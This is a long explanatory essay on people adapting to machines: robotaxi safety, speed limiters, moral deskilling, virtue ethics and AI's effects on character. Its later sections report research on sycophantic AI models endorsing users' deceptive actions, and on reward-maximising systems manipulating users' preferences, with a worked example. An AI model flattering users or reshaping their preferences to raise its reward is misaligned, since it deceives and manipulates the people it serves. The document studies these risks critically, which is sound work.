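Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

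The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver is safer than that average, so the study does not show that she would be safer by driving like a Waymo. It also provides no evidence about other companies' cars.

The study ends before the change Bindley described, and more assertive cars might crash more. Waymo's figures run to June 2026 and cover 271 million driverless miles, over four-fifths of them driven after 2024. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo chose the method, but the result is close enough to the institute's to suggest that the cars are still much safer than the average driver.

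A good average safety record can hide a specific fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes how federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after the recall. Waymo's cars are safer than people overall, but people should certainly not copy how they behave around stopped school buses.

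#### Does the mismatch cause crashes?

In the table, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although with only 13 such crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less often to 3% more often. If human drivers often misjudged Waymo's cars, they would probably run into them more often than into each other.

Waymo's larger data set is consistent with some mismatch between how its cars drive and what other drivers expect. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Perhaps people still expect a Waymo to drive on when it stops, or perhaps any car, however well it drives, can do little about the driver behind it. Comparing Waymo's cars with equally cautious human drivers would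 help separate these explanations.

A company can also create a new mismatch by fixing an old one. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian Bindley interviewed, was on a crossing when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. This surprised him because he was used to Waymos following the rules strictly. The company had changed the cars after he had adapted to them. Human driving habits also change, but a software update can change a whole fleet at once.

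The evidence for this premise is therefore weaker than the evidence that Waymo's cars are safe. Mismatches probably cause some crashes, but nothing suggests that they make these cars more dangerous to other road users than ordinary cars are.

#### What would adapting cost?

New York City fitted about 500 of its own vehicles with limiters that prevent acceleration beyond a set margin above the speed limit. NYC DCAS's *NYC Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024) analysed 270 of them and found a 64% drop in speeding. *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024), by the European road safety group ETSC, defines speeding here as time spent more than 11 miles per hour over the limit. ETSC says the drop is relative to a control group, but NYC DCAS says it is relative to the period before the limiters. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker evidence, since other things may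 also have changed, but the drop is large.

The limiters don't seem to have hindered the drivers much. Drivers could press a button to suspend the limiter for 15 seconds. Early in the trial, according to Cities Today, they did so about 600 times in almost 215,000 kilometres, or about once every 360 kilometres.

Mecacci and colleagues say that making people adapt can also reduce autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice and privacy. A truck driver in Canada argued in court that a mandatory speed limiter violated his fundamental freedoms. Nyholm and Smids reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical possibility of speeding.

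This argument addresses drivers who want to speed, but not those who want to be trusted to obey the limit. Some legal theorists hold that part of human dignity is being able to apply the law to oneself. On this view, a speed limiter is most insulting to careful drivers, who would have kept to the limit anyway. Nyholm and Smids answer that safety matters more in traffic than the chance to show obedience, and that drivers still have plenty of other rules to apply to themselves. They add that protection from being killed is also part of a dignified life. Their answer seems right for a device that hardly affects careful drivers, but it would be less convincing for a car that corrected everything a driver did.

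Most laws on speed limiters also leave drivers some freedom. New cars in the European Union have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, but Highways News' *Cars will “slow down if drivers are speeding” under EU safety tech* notes that drivers can switch it off each day. In the United States, *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026) by Families for Safe Streets, which campaigned for these laws, counts nine jurisdictions with speed limiter laws for dangerous or repeat offenders. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2029, will make offenders pay for the device but let them override it three times a month, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

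#### Do the premises support the conclusion?

None of these American laws depends on automated cars. Campaigners say speeding killed more than 11,000 people in the United States in 2024, and those deaths would justify limiters for repeat offenders even if every car had a human driver. Automated cars are at most an extra reason for limiters, so limiters are a poor test of whether people should adapt to machines.

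A speed limiter would not prevent the crash at the amber light either, because both cars were already travelling at 50 km/h. A collision warning might, if it cut the second driver's reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 0.7. Leaving a two-second gap, which driving instructors recommend behind any car, would also work and requires only a little patience.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without comparing how easily each side could prevent the next crash. It might be easier to change the automated car, for example by having it signal earlier that it is going to stop. A lower average crash rate for one kind of car doesn't show which side should change.

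Nyholm and Smids also argue that once automated cars offer a much safer way of driving, people who keep driving themselves have a duty to take extra precautions. Similarly, a landlord could not be blamed for lacking smoke alarms before anyone sold them, but going without them is negligent now that they cost a few euros. The argument is good where the safer option is available and affordable. It has little force against a nurse who drives to a night shift in a village that no robotaxi serves, although she may still have ordinary reasons to drive carefully.

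### Adjustment that nobody decides on

Legislators at least debate speed limiters. People also adjust to machines without anyone asking them to, and sometimes without noticing.

In *User Adaptation* (2008), Catherine Smith and Paul Kantor had 36 people carry out 12 searches each, using either a standard search engine or one of two versions the researchers had deliberately made worse. People with the worse versions were just as successful, because they changed how they searched. Their own effort made up for the fault, so a company that measured only users' success would have seen no difference between the systems and no reason to fix the worse ones.

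People may also change their behaviour to influence what a machine learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI system to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants rejected more unfair offers than the others, even when they would never face the AI system themselves. This cost them money. The difference persisted in a later session, when they knew they were no longer training anything.

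The participants may well have approved of their behavior, since they were trying to teach a machine to be fair. But the machine learned from people who behaved unusually because they were teaching it, so an engineer would have been wrong to treat their answers as a record of how people normally play.

Speech seems to be changing with even less intention. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined more than 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and over 770,000 podcast episodes in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). They found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some of the speakers may have been reading out text written by a chatbot. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), by Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, reduces that worry by using 22.1 million words of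 unscripted podcast conversation. Such words became moderately more common there too, while the use of their synonyms showed no clear trend.

These comparisons over time can't prove that chatbots caused the change, because some of the words may already have been growing more popular. If chatbots did cause it, saying "delve" more often does little harm. But people who never use a chatbot can pick the word up from people who do, so they have no practical way to opt out.

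### When a demand to adapt is fair

The benefit of adapting has to justify the effort and exceed the benefit of changing the machine instead. The search experiment is a reason for caution. People can often make up for a machine's faults, but a machine without those faults would usually be better.

It also matters whether the people who adapt are the ones who benefit. A person who picks up her cables for her own robot vacuum cleaner gets the clean floor herself. When someone else benefits, a large total benefit is not enough to justify asking a person to adapt. If one resident had to pick up cables every day so that a neighbour could have a clean floor, he could reasonably refuse, however dirty the floor was.

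A change that people can undo requires less justification, because they can find out whether it was a mistake. People should also have a say in the change, especially when it burdens them without benefiting them. A vote or a negotiation can reveal burdens that the people demanding the change overlooked, though it can't make a pointless demand reasonable.

New York's law on repeat offenders does well by these standards. Atlanta's school district made a different sort of demand when it urged its bus drivers to take extra care if they see a Waymo near a stop, after recording nine cases since May 2025 in which Waymos illegally passed school buses.

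| | Limiters for repeat offenders in New York | Extra care by bus drivers in Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | Fewer deaths from speeding | Possibly an injury prevented, but correct software would be better |
| Who receives it | Everyone on the road | The children, and Waymo, whose cars can keep running |
| Who bears the cost | Drivers with 16 camera violations in a year | Bus drivers, who did nothing wrong |
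| Can it be undone? | Yes, after at least a year | Yes, but not safely until the cars improve |
| Who had a say? | Voters, through the legislature | Neither the drivers nor the district put the cars on the road |

The district was right to warn its drivers, because children needed protection before the software could be fixed. But it was unfair of Waymo to leave the drivers to deal with the problem. In Austin, the school district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. A temporary duty to take care would be fairer if the company had to pay for it and fix the fault by a deadline.

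### Pedestrians

Pedestrians could adapt to automated cars by crossing only at marked crossings, or by wearing a device that buzzes when a car approaches. Mecacci and colleagues point out that pedestrians, unlike passengers, had no choice about the arrival of these cars. They quote expert advisers to the European Commission, who wrote that automated cars should adapt to vulnerable road users, and that these road users should not be expected to adapt to new dangers.

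The robotaxi figures strengthen this position. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. Pedestrians presumably crossed the road much as they always had, so they seem to be getting most of the possible benefit without adapting. Teoh and colleagues found only one crash with a pedestrian in their sample, which is too few to confirm or refute Waymo's figure.

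Supporters of stricter rules could answer that pedestrians may exploit the cars' caution. If people learn that an automated car will always stop, some will step out in front of it whenever they like, and traffic could come to a standstill. Asking them not to do that seems fair, but the law and good manners already require the same restraint around human drivers.

A new restriction is harder to justify. Suppose a city fences off a street so that driverless taxis can move faster. Each day, 20,000 passengers save 30 seconds and 5,000 pedestrians lose a minute walking to the next crossing. The passengers gain 10,000 minutes and the pedestrians lose 5,000, so the fence saves time overall. But the pedestrians get nothing in return, and someone with a walking frame may lose ten minutes. The city could make the plan fairer by adding crossings, consulting residents first and using a fence that is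 easy to remove.

### Workers directed by software

An employer can demand more adaptation than a city can, because workers who refuse may lose their jobs. Imagine a warehouse where software uses a headset to direct each worker to the next shelf. It also sets the pace, and raises it from 90 items an hour to 120. At €15 an hour, the wages for picking 960 items fall from €160 to €120, the pay for one eight-hour shift.

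Following the software's route is probably a fair demand, because it saves the worker some walking and she could easily go back to choosing her own. The faster pace is probably less fair if her pay and hours stay the same, because the company then keeps the whole €40 while she does a third more lifting. The company can lower the pace again at any time, but doing so would not undo an injury to her back.

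The company might say that she accepted the pace when she took the job. This defence is weak if the pace was only 90 items an hour then, for the same reason that installing an assistant in January is weak evidence of consent to an update in March. The defence is stronger if the workers or their union negotiated the new pace, received part of the €40 and can insist on a slower pace if injuries rise.

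Software also directed the drivers in New York's trial, but their case looks much better. The limiter only required them to obey a law that already applied to them, the vehicles belonged to the city, and the drivers had a button to press when the limiter was wrong. The woman in the warehouse would have a similar protection if she could pause the headset without explaining herself to a supervisor.

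## Effects on habits and character

A warehouse worker who follows a headset's route for a year gets almost no practice in choosing routes herself. If the headset breaks, she may be slower than before she started using it. She has lost only a skill, which the company can teach her again. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle think people can lose parts of their character in a similar way.

### How practice forms character

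In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that people become just by acting justly and brave by acting bravely, in the same way that they become builders by building. Practice can also make them worse, since someone who keeps building badly becomes a bad builder.

Habituation takes more than repetition. Tollon (2024), in *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics*, uses Aristotle's example of good temper. A good-tempered person gets angry about injustice but not about the colour of somebody's shirt, and stays angry for about as long as the injustice deserves. There is no rule for how long that is, and people learn it partly by getting it wrong. Aristotle used the term "practical wisdom" for the ability to judge such things in particular situations.

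This leads to a worry about machines:

1. People form their character by what they repeatedly do, which includes noticing things, making decisions and putting up with difficulty.
2. Machines that prompt people, decide for them or smooth things over change how often they do these things.
3. So machines can change people's character, even if each single result is fine.

Suppose a man's AI assistant turns his angry messages into polite ones before they go out. His colleagues may like him better for it. But he no longer has to calm down before he writes, so he may stay as hot-tempered as he was and still lose his temper in meetings, where the assistant can't rewrite what he says. If the assistant instead held each message for an hour and then showed it to him again, he would still have to calm himself down.

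The argument doesn't say whether machines will make people better or worse. That depends on what they stop practising and what they practise instead.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of moral skills through technology "moral deskilling". She takes the idea from debates about work. In the twentieth century, automation made much of what machinists and craftsmen knew worthless to employers, while engineers and office workers had to learn new skills. Vallor thinks technology could change moral skills in a similar way, and discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. A soldier who leaves the decision to fire to an automated weapon gets no practice in restraint. A man whose robot washes and feeds his mother may never learn the patience that caring for her would have taught him.

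Vallor doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. The same robot could do the heavy lifting that exhausts the man, leaving him enough energy to be patient. But she is wary about work. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she argues that current technical, political and economic conditions may break the historical pattern of automation eventually giving people new fields to become expert in.

Some of the clearest evidence of deskilling concerns professional skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational,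 so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop.

A similar decline in patience is harder to detect, because nobody records how often people should have been patient and weren't. It may also be harder to reverse, because a person who has become callous may see nothing wrong, whereas a doctor who learns that she is missing adenomas will want to improve.

### Capacity-hostile environments

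In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) distinguishes ordinary skills from core human capacities. Losing a skill such as basket-weaving may be harmless, because people can spend the time on something else. The capacities to know, create, form relationships and use one's willpower are different because, in Ferdman's view, a good life consists partly in using them well. For example, someone who reaches the top of Mount Everest by helicopter gets the view but has not achieved what a climber has.

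People develop these capacities with the help of others, who show them both how to do something and that it is worth doing well. Someone who has only ever thought superficially doesn't know what she is missing, so she has little reason to try harder. If enough people are in her position, nobody will be left to teach others.

Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they offer people few invitations to develop and use their capacities, and "capacity-conducive" if they encourage people to do so. The lack of invitations matters most when it is lasting and widespread and discourages people from making up for it elsewhere. A washing machine replaces drudgery without affecting the rest of life. An assistant that plans someone's day, words her apologies and tells her how to fill a free hour replaces small decisions in many parts of her life, and people need practice with small decisions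 to make large ones well.

Ferdman's main example is planning. The scheduling app Sunsama shows users their tasks each morning, fits the tasks into the day, and tells users when to take a break. Ferdman worries that people who rely on such tools become plan-followers instead of plan-formers. To form a plan, a person has to begin deliberating, choose between options, and make the choice fit with her other plans and with other people's. Following an assistant's plan requires less of this, and if the plan fails, she can blame the assistant instead of learning from the failure.

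The argument relies on a contrast between skilled action, which the person initiates, and habit, which something in the environment triggers. But the environment can also trigger highly skilled action, such as a goalkeeper's dive, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. A woman who rejects two of her assistant's plans and rewrites half of the third uses much the same judgement as she would without the assistant. How much practice she gets probably depends on how often she changes or refuses a plan, which researchers could count.

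Ferdman concludes that it is unrealistic to expect users to be "virtuous superheroes" who resist deskilling by willpower. Users can already ask a chatbot to make them less dependent on it, but few will. Designers could instead set time limits, suggest unexpected options, and gradually hand the planning back to the user. They are better placed to do this than a tired user, although a company that earns money from use has little reason to reduce it.

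People who don't share Ferdman's idea of a good life may be less worried. Someone who hates planning, for example, may be glad to hand it over. But Ferdman accepts that this is harmless if it lets the person use their capacities in other activities, so the two sides may disagree little about someone who spends the time saved teaching neighbours to grow vegetables.

### Do people have stable characters to lose?

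Some philosophers doubt that character explains much of what people do. They rely on experiments such as one that psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. Theology students had to walk to another building to give a talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference.

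Tollon uses the term "situationist challenge" for the objection to virtue ethics that circumstances explain people's behaviour better than their traits do. If that is right, it seems pointless to ask what technology does to their traits.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. More than a third of the students with time to spare walked past, and a few of those in a hurry stopped, so people in the same situation behaved differently. Observing someone on one afternoon also can't show whether they are reliably kind over a year. But the experiment suggests that a minor circumstance can outweigh good intentions.

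If that is true, technology matters more, because it creates many of these circumstances. A calendar assistant that removes every gap between meetings keeps its user as rushed as the late students all day. She may then help fewer people even though she is no less kind.

Tollon accepts the evidence and, following the philosopher Mark Alfano, replies that people also create the situations that influence them. For example, someone who wants to be healthier can wear a fitness tracker, and Tollon thinks that using it thoughtfully can be part of being virtuous. Vallor is more sceptical, because trackers record only what is easy to count and can overwhelm people with useless information.

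The woman who gets the evening offers can also shape her own situation. If she switches off work notices on Sunday, she won't have to resist one on a dull Tuesday. But she can do this only if the company lets her turn them off.

### Agency as reaction

The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner goes further than the situationists. Tollon (2023), in *Reactive agency and technology*, explains Bittner's view that acting for a reason is always a response to something in the world, as when a chess player moves her pawn because her opponent's castle is threatening her bishop. Bittner describes rational agents as animals "sniffing their way through the world".

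On this view, self-mastery is an illusion. Someone who leaves chocolate on the shelf at the supermarket checkout for the sake of her health has merely given in to a different temptation from someone who buys it. An assistant's offer at half past eight therefore only gives the woman something else to respond to, and does not threaten her agency.

Tollon finds it implausible that the reasons for an action all lie outside the agent. People sometimes act on false beliefs, which also caused trouble for Dancy's account of reasons. The objection that matters more for character is that, on this view, an action reveals little about who the agent is. If two women get the same email notification and one answers her mail while the other puts the phone down, the notification can't explain the difference, but their values and habits might.

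Tollon keeps Bittner's emphasis on context and asks who creates the contexts people react to, and for what purpose. On Aristotle's account, these reactions also accumulate, so each time the woman responds to the notice, she may become slightly more inclined to respond to the next one.

### Machines that help people improve

If practice forms character, machines could also help people practise the right things. Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?*, propose "virtuous robotics", the design of robots that support people's moral development. According to UNSW's *To the future*, such a robot can remind, coach or encourage people, who then make the moral choice themselves. The robot therefore doesn't have to work out what is right.

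Kasper, a child-sized robot for children with autism and learning difficulties, says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when the child touches it gently. *Robotics Aids for Character Building* (Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues, 2021), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes a study in which children learned to recycle by playing with a robot, and calls its evidence "decisive". The study may show decisively whether a robot can teach recycling, but to find out whether the children had become more considerate, researchers would have to check whether they still sorted their rubbish months later with no robot in the room, and perhaps whether they also treated other shared things with more care.

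The proposal is compatible with Ferdman's worry. A child gets no practice if a robot sorts the rubbish for her, but she still makes the decision if it asks her which bin to use. Ferdman also accepts that assistants could serve as training wheels, but points out that a good human mentor knows when to stop helping. Most assistants, by contrast, are always available and always offer to do more.

### Whether prompted conduct is a person's own

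Suppose a man's AI assistant reminds him every Sunday to ring his mother, and he does. He might ring because he is considerate, or just because he does what the assistant tells him.

Aristotle discussed a related puzzle about how people can become just by acting justly, if they must already be just to act that way. He answered that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or at another person's prompting, but he knows grammar only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge. Similarly, a person acts as a just person would only if he knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a settled disposition. Prompted conduct can therefore be a step toward virtue, though it is not yet virtue.

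How much of the man's conduct is his own depends on what the assistant contributes:

- If he loves his mother but loses track of the days, the reminder only makes up for his poor memory. It does him no more harm than a diary would.
- If he rings only to make the notification disappear, his mother still gets her call, but it says little about his character.
- If the assistant tells him during the call to ask about her hip, it is doing the paying attention that would have made him considerate.

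An AI assistant might remind a man to ring his mother every Sunday. An obvious test of the reminder's effect is to withdraw it gradually. The assistant could remind him every week in January, every other week in February and not at all in March. If he keeps ringing, he has formed a habit. If he stops, the result is ambiguous, because he may love his mother as much as ever but forget. A better sign is how he reacts when he notices that he missed a Sunday.

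Good conduct can still be a person's own when it depends on help. Aristotle thought that lawmakers make citizens good by getting them into good habits, and most people behave better among friends who expect it of them. If a man uses a reminder to call his mother because he wants to be someone who calls her, the calls seem to be his own. They seem less so if a company chose that purpose and he has never thought about it.

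### Cruelty and kindness to robots

How people treat machines may also reflect their character. In 2015 the company Boston Dynamics published a video in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers wrote that they felt sorry for the robot.

A common argument is that cruelty to robots is wrong because it makes people crueller to animals and other people. Kant made a similar argument about cruelty to animals. But the argument about robots rests on an empirical claim, and researchers have argued for decades over a similar claim about violent video games. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, therefore looks for an explanation that doesn't depend on it. He imagines a man who is always polite to his white robot butler but swears at and beats his black one, which shows something bad about the man however he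 later treats people and animals.

Sparrow doesn't think that kindness to robots shows anything good. Someone who pats her robot dog every day and takes it for walks is not, in his view, being kind. He gives two reasons why kindness to robots differs from cruelty to them. First, people judge failed attempts at good and evil differently. Attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help is much less admirable than real help. Second, virtue, unlike cruelty, requires practical wisdom, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness.

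He allows some exceptions. Someone who winces when she sees a robot dog kicked may do so out of concern for real dogs, and that is evidence of a kind disposition. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog might also treat it with genuine kindness.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has replied that vice needs practical wisdom too, because a person has to know a robot's weak points to harm it. But this is what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to achieve any aim, good or bad. A better objection is that Sparrow judges the two cases by different standards. He condemns the man who beats his robot butler for the disposition this reveals, although the man hurts nobody. By the same standard, the woman with the robot dog should get some credit for her disposition. Sparrow partly concedes this when he says that her behaviour is some evidence of a kind disposition. That leaves only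 the claim that patting a robot is not itself a kind act, which is plausible but more limited.

Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people judge as Sparrow describes. They assigned each of 146 American adults to one of ten levels of behaviour, from very bad to very good. Each participant read four short stories in which somebody treated a robot at that level, then rated the person's virtue on 24 questions and how permissible the behaviour was on three more.

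The worst behaviour lowered virtue ratings about as far below neutral as the best behaviour raised them above it. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5.5 is neutral, the ratings averaged about 3.1 for the worst behaviour and 7.9 for the best. If Sparrow is right about people's intuitions, bad behaviour should have moved the ratings further from neutral than good behaviour did.

An important weakness of the experiment is that answers to the three questions about permissibility were only weakly correlated. Their reliability score was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Wang and colleagues had used the same questions to select the stories, so the worst and best stories may not have been equally extreme. Sparrow had the impression, from presenting his work at conferences and seminars, that many people share his intuitions. The result still counts against that impression, but it doesn't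 refute his argument that people should judge this way.

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) claim that mistreating robots strengthens bad traits as well as revealing them. This follows Aristotle's view that people develop character traits through practice. They acknowledge that systematic long-term experiments are lacking.

### Evidence on moral conduct

There is better evidence about how AI affects people's moral conduct in the short term. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported after a die roll, so lying could earn them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest when they had to give it explicit rules, and between 12% and 16% were when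 they only had to set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

A likely reason is that someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who chooses "profit" can leave it to the machine. The people who set goals were presumably no less honest by nature than the others, since the groups were assigned at random. So the experiment supports the situationists, and the difference between the groups is even larger than the one between the punctual and the late theology students. But a manager who delegates his expense claims in this way every month is also training himself not to look at what a machine does for him.

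Flattery from AI models can affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

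The experiment measured what people said they would do, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. Still, admitting fault is hard and takes practice, and a flattering assistant gives people an excuse to avoid it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations, looking for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a user might ask whether her partner is a bad person and accept Claude's verdict, or send him a message exactly as Claude wrote it.

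Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 4,800 such cases daily. Milder cases were much more common. The rate is weak evidence of how many people's values changed, because the researchers saw only the conversations and not what users did afterwards.

Users rated conversations that could lead them to defer to the assistant's judgement more highly than other conversations. But when they seemed to have acted on that judgement, their ratings were lower than usual, and some expressed regret. A company that trains its assistant on users' immediate ratings could therefore encourage them to hand over judgements they later wish they had made themselves.

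### From one conversation to a character

None of these studies shows a change of character. A trait should appear in different situations and remain when the person is no longer using the machine. The people who set a goal for the die-rolling machine may have been honest at the supermarket an hour later. One flattering conversation could leave somebody stubborn for an afternoon, while a year of them might change how she argues with everyone.

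Researchers could measure such a change by giving 500 of 1,000 volunteers an assistant for a year, then taking it away. Over the following months, they could ask friends and colleagues how often each volunteer kept promises, listened or admitted mistakes. The friends and colleagues shouldn't know who had the assistant, but that would be hard to hide from them for a year.

Existing long-term experiments are shorter and measure other things. Kalla's lasted eight weeks but concerned political attitudes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the reverse.

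In the ultimatum-game experiments, people who had rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI system kept rejecting them in a later session. This hints that habits can outlast their purpose, but it is still far from showing a change in a character trait. Even in medicine, where outcomes are much easier to count, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call for studies that follow people over time in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. For now, the claim that AI systems change people's character rests mainly on Aristotle's theory and on short-term effects that would matter if they accumulated.

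### Judging influence by the preferences it produced

Even a perfect long-term study would leave a philosophical problem unsolved. Suppose that before the evening offers began, the woman gave a free evening a value of 8 and a cleared inbox a value of 5. After months of prompts, she gives a free evening a 4 and a cleared inbox a 9. She now answers her mail most evenings and is glad to do it.

| When she gives the scores | Free evening | Cleared inbox | Effect of replacing a free evening with mail |
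|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompts | 8 | 5 | Loss of 3 |
| After the prompts | 4 | 9 | Gain of 5 |

Methods for training AI systems to do what people want usually assume that people's preferences stay the same. If a system can change those preferences, it may do better by its own measure by making people want what it can easily supply. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

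The evening example shows how this could happen. Suppose the woman's scores change all at once after 100 evenings of prompts, and the system tries to maximise the total of the scores she gives each evening. If it leaves her alone, she has a free evening worth 8 every night. If it prompts her, she gets 5 on each of the first 100 evenings and 9 on each evening after.

- Over one year, leaving her alone gives 365 × 8 = 2,920. Prompting gives 100 × 5 + 265 × 9 = 2,885, so the system leaves her alone.
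- Over two years, leaving her alone gives 730 × 8 = 5,840. Prompting gives 100 × 5 + 630 × 9 = 6,170, so the system prompts her.

The system can change her without being instructed to if it plans far enough ahead, which people would normally consider an improvement. The calculation also assumes that her rating of 9 afterwards means more satisfaction than her 8 before, but she might just have started to use the scale differently.

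If we judge a technology's influence by what a person wanted beforehand, its prompting cannot change the standard. But this standard would also condemn changes that people are right to welcome. A man who finds exercise tedious in spring may love it by autumn, and it would be odd to call that a loss because he used to prefer being inactive.

Her later preferences reflect what her life is like now, and it can seem disrespectful to dismiss her contentment. But if we judge the prompts by those preferences, almost any influence is acceptable as long as it is thorough enough. By this standard, the company would have wronged her if the prompts had made her answer her mail and resent it, but not if they also made her content to do it.

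Her informed preferences are the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. She might learn that the company's revenue rose with each notice, or that her colleagues never needed an answer before morning. She could also spend a month without prompts to remind herself what free evenings are like. Suppose she then scores a free evening at 7 and a cleared inbox at 6. By this standard, the prompts make each evening 1 point worse for her, a much smaller loss than her earlier scores suggest.

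This is probably the best of the three standards, but it is hard to apply. A month without prompts may change her preferences again, so it isn't a neutral way to discover them. Someone also has to choose which facts she sees, and if the assistant chooses, it can influence the result. Some facts may be impossible to convey in advance, as in Akhlaghi's example of becoming a parent.

Another option is to require that both her earlier and her later self approve of a change. The evening offers would fail this test because her earlier self objects. The man's exercise would also fail, unless he had wanted in spring to become someone who enjoys it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

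Aristotle would ask whether the woman is living well, rather than whether her preferences are satisfied. He would also ask whether she has become more conscientious or merely unable to leave a message alone. He couldn't tell from her scores, since both kinds of person might give a cleared inbox a 9. One difference is that a conscientious woman could still ignore her mail on an evening when a friend needed her.
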